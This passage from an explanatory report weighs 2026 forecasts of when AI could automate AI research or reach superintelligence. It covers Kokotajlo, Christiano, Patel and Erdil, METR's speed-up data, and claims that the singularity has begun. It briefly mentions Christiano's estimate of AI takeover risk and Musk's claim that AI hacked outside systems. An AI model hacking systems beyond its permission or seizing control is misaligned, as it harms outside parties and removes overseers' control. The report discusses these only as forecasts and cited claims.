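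Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. The group responded partly by keeping the model and selecting the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. In those histories, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the speed-up from AI in May to have been only 1.2 times. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

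I think the earliest of these dates deserves the least weight. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event happened, the model may be wrong in ways that also affect the rare histories that match what happened. A search for the mistake reached no strong conclusion. The figure of 1.7 is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, as METR guessed for its central estimate, the pace without AI would be 1.06 or 1.4 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.2 or 2.1. The simple extrapolations are less ambitious, and most of them still point to 2027, though one relies on self-reported productivity.

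Christiano had earlier argued for the slower path, but in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon afterwards doubled world output in a single year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and Christiano's 2018 prediction would fail. The prediction could still hold if the wider economy took several years to make use of such AI. So his one-in-three chance does not contradict the prediction, but it makes failure much more plausible than it seemed in 2018.

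Christiano's argument relies heavily on AI's progress in mathematics. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said that AI had produced more advances in October than mathematicians had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expected much faster gains within a year or two for this reason.

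Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in this essay he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. Toby Ord has pointed out that AI solves well-defined problems far better than it invents new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know which training method works.

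He also cited AI use at OpenAI, where the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it does not mean that discoveries also rose sevenfold. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agreed with critics that today's models cannot automate all office work because they lack basic learning abilities. His forecast requires AI to automate AI research first and overcome those limits afterwards.

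Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected slower progress from the same evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, would produce an explosion within three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. He thought there was too little evidence that the feedback would continue through many large improvements before running out, though he did not dispute that AI was helping researchers.

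Kokotajlo and Erdil are closer than their dates suggest. Evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. A single outcome will not be strong evidence of who was the better forecaster. A common score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If no explosion comes, a forecast of 20% scores 0.04 and one of 60% scores 0.36. If one does come, they score 0.64 and 0.16. Their predictions for 2027 can be checked sooner. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

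| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best people | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | About one in three within a year |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
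| Erdil | Explosion from software alone | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes this century | Median of 2050 |

The shorter forecasts do not independently confirm one another. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report, from which Anthropic removed the most important evidence. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also helped Patel with his essay. Zvi agreed with the direction of the revisions but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complained that people should have adjusted months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own acceleration.

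Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published richer data and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI's staff also used AI heavily, so heavy use does not reliably double the pace. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating research, or part of its apparent speed-up may come from a low starting point.

### Whether the threshold is already behind us

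In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said that the singularity had begun. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk cites as evidence that AI had hacked outside systems and solved open mathematical problems. Both results are impressive, but neither shows that improvements in AI are causing larger improvements. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the hacking on poor security. He added that people have always used tools to make better tools, as programmers have done since the first compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Compilers helped people write better compilers for decades without runaway growth, because each gave only limited help with the next. But Crowcroft also thought that AI that drives most of its own improvement was "certainly a thing slowly arriving".

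What would refute Altman and Musk depends on what they mean.

| Possible meaning | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| AI is already superintelligent | People still do better at important kinds of intellectual work |
| Nobody can forecast AI any more | Forecasts made in advance keep coming true |
| Runaway growth has begun | The pace of progress stops rising while companies keep adding chips and trying to go faster |

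The claim about superintelligence already fails. In November, Epoch AI tested six leading models, and none met the standard it expects of its own employees. The psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a harder test of ten tasks, drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. AI may be close to passing the scientific part, since an Anthropic mathematician used Claude in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and a computer checked every step of the proof. Failing the other tasks would not rule out runaway growth, because improving AI does not require skills such as screenwriting.

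The claim about forecasting is also too strong. The record score set in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index was just inside the range Epoch AI had projected from its trend line in September. Forecasters could still predict the score two months ahead, even if they could not say what people would do with the models.

Runaway growth is harder to rule out. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that people will recognise a singularity only in hindsight. But a claim that runaway growth began in summer 2026 implies that the pace will keep rising in 2027. If Anthropic is still improving its models at about twice the old rate in November 2027, with more chips and no agreement to slow down, AI will have caused a change of slope, but the claim of runaway growth will have failed for that year. METR's current range of 1.3 to 3 times is too wide for this check, because the pace could rise by half and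 stay inside it.
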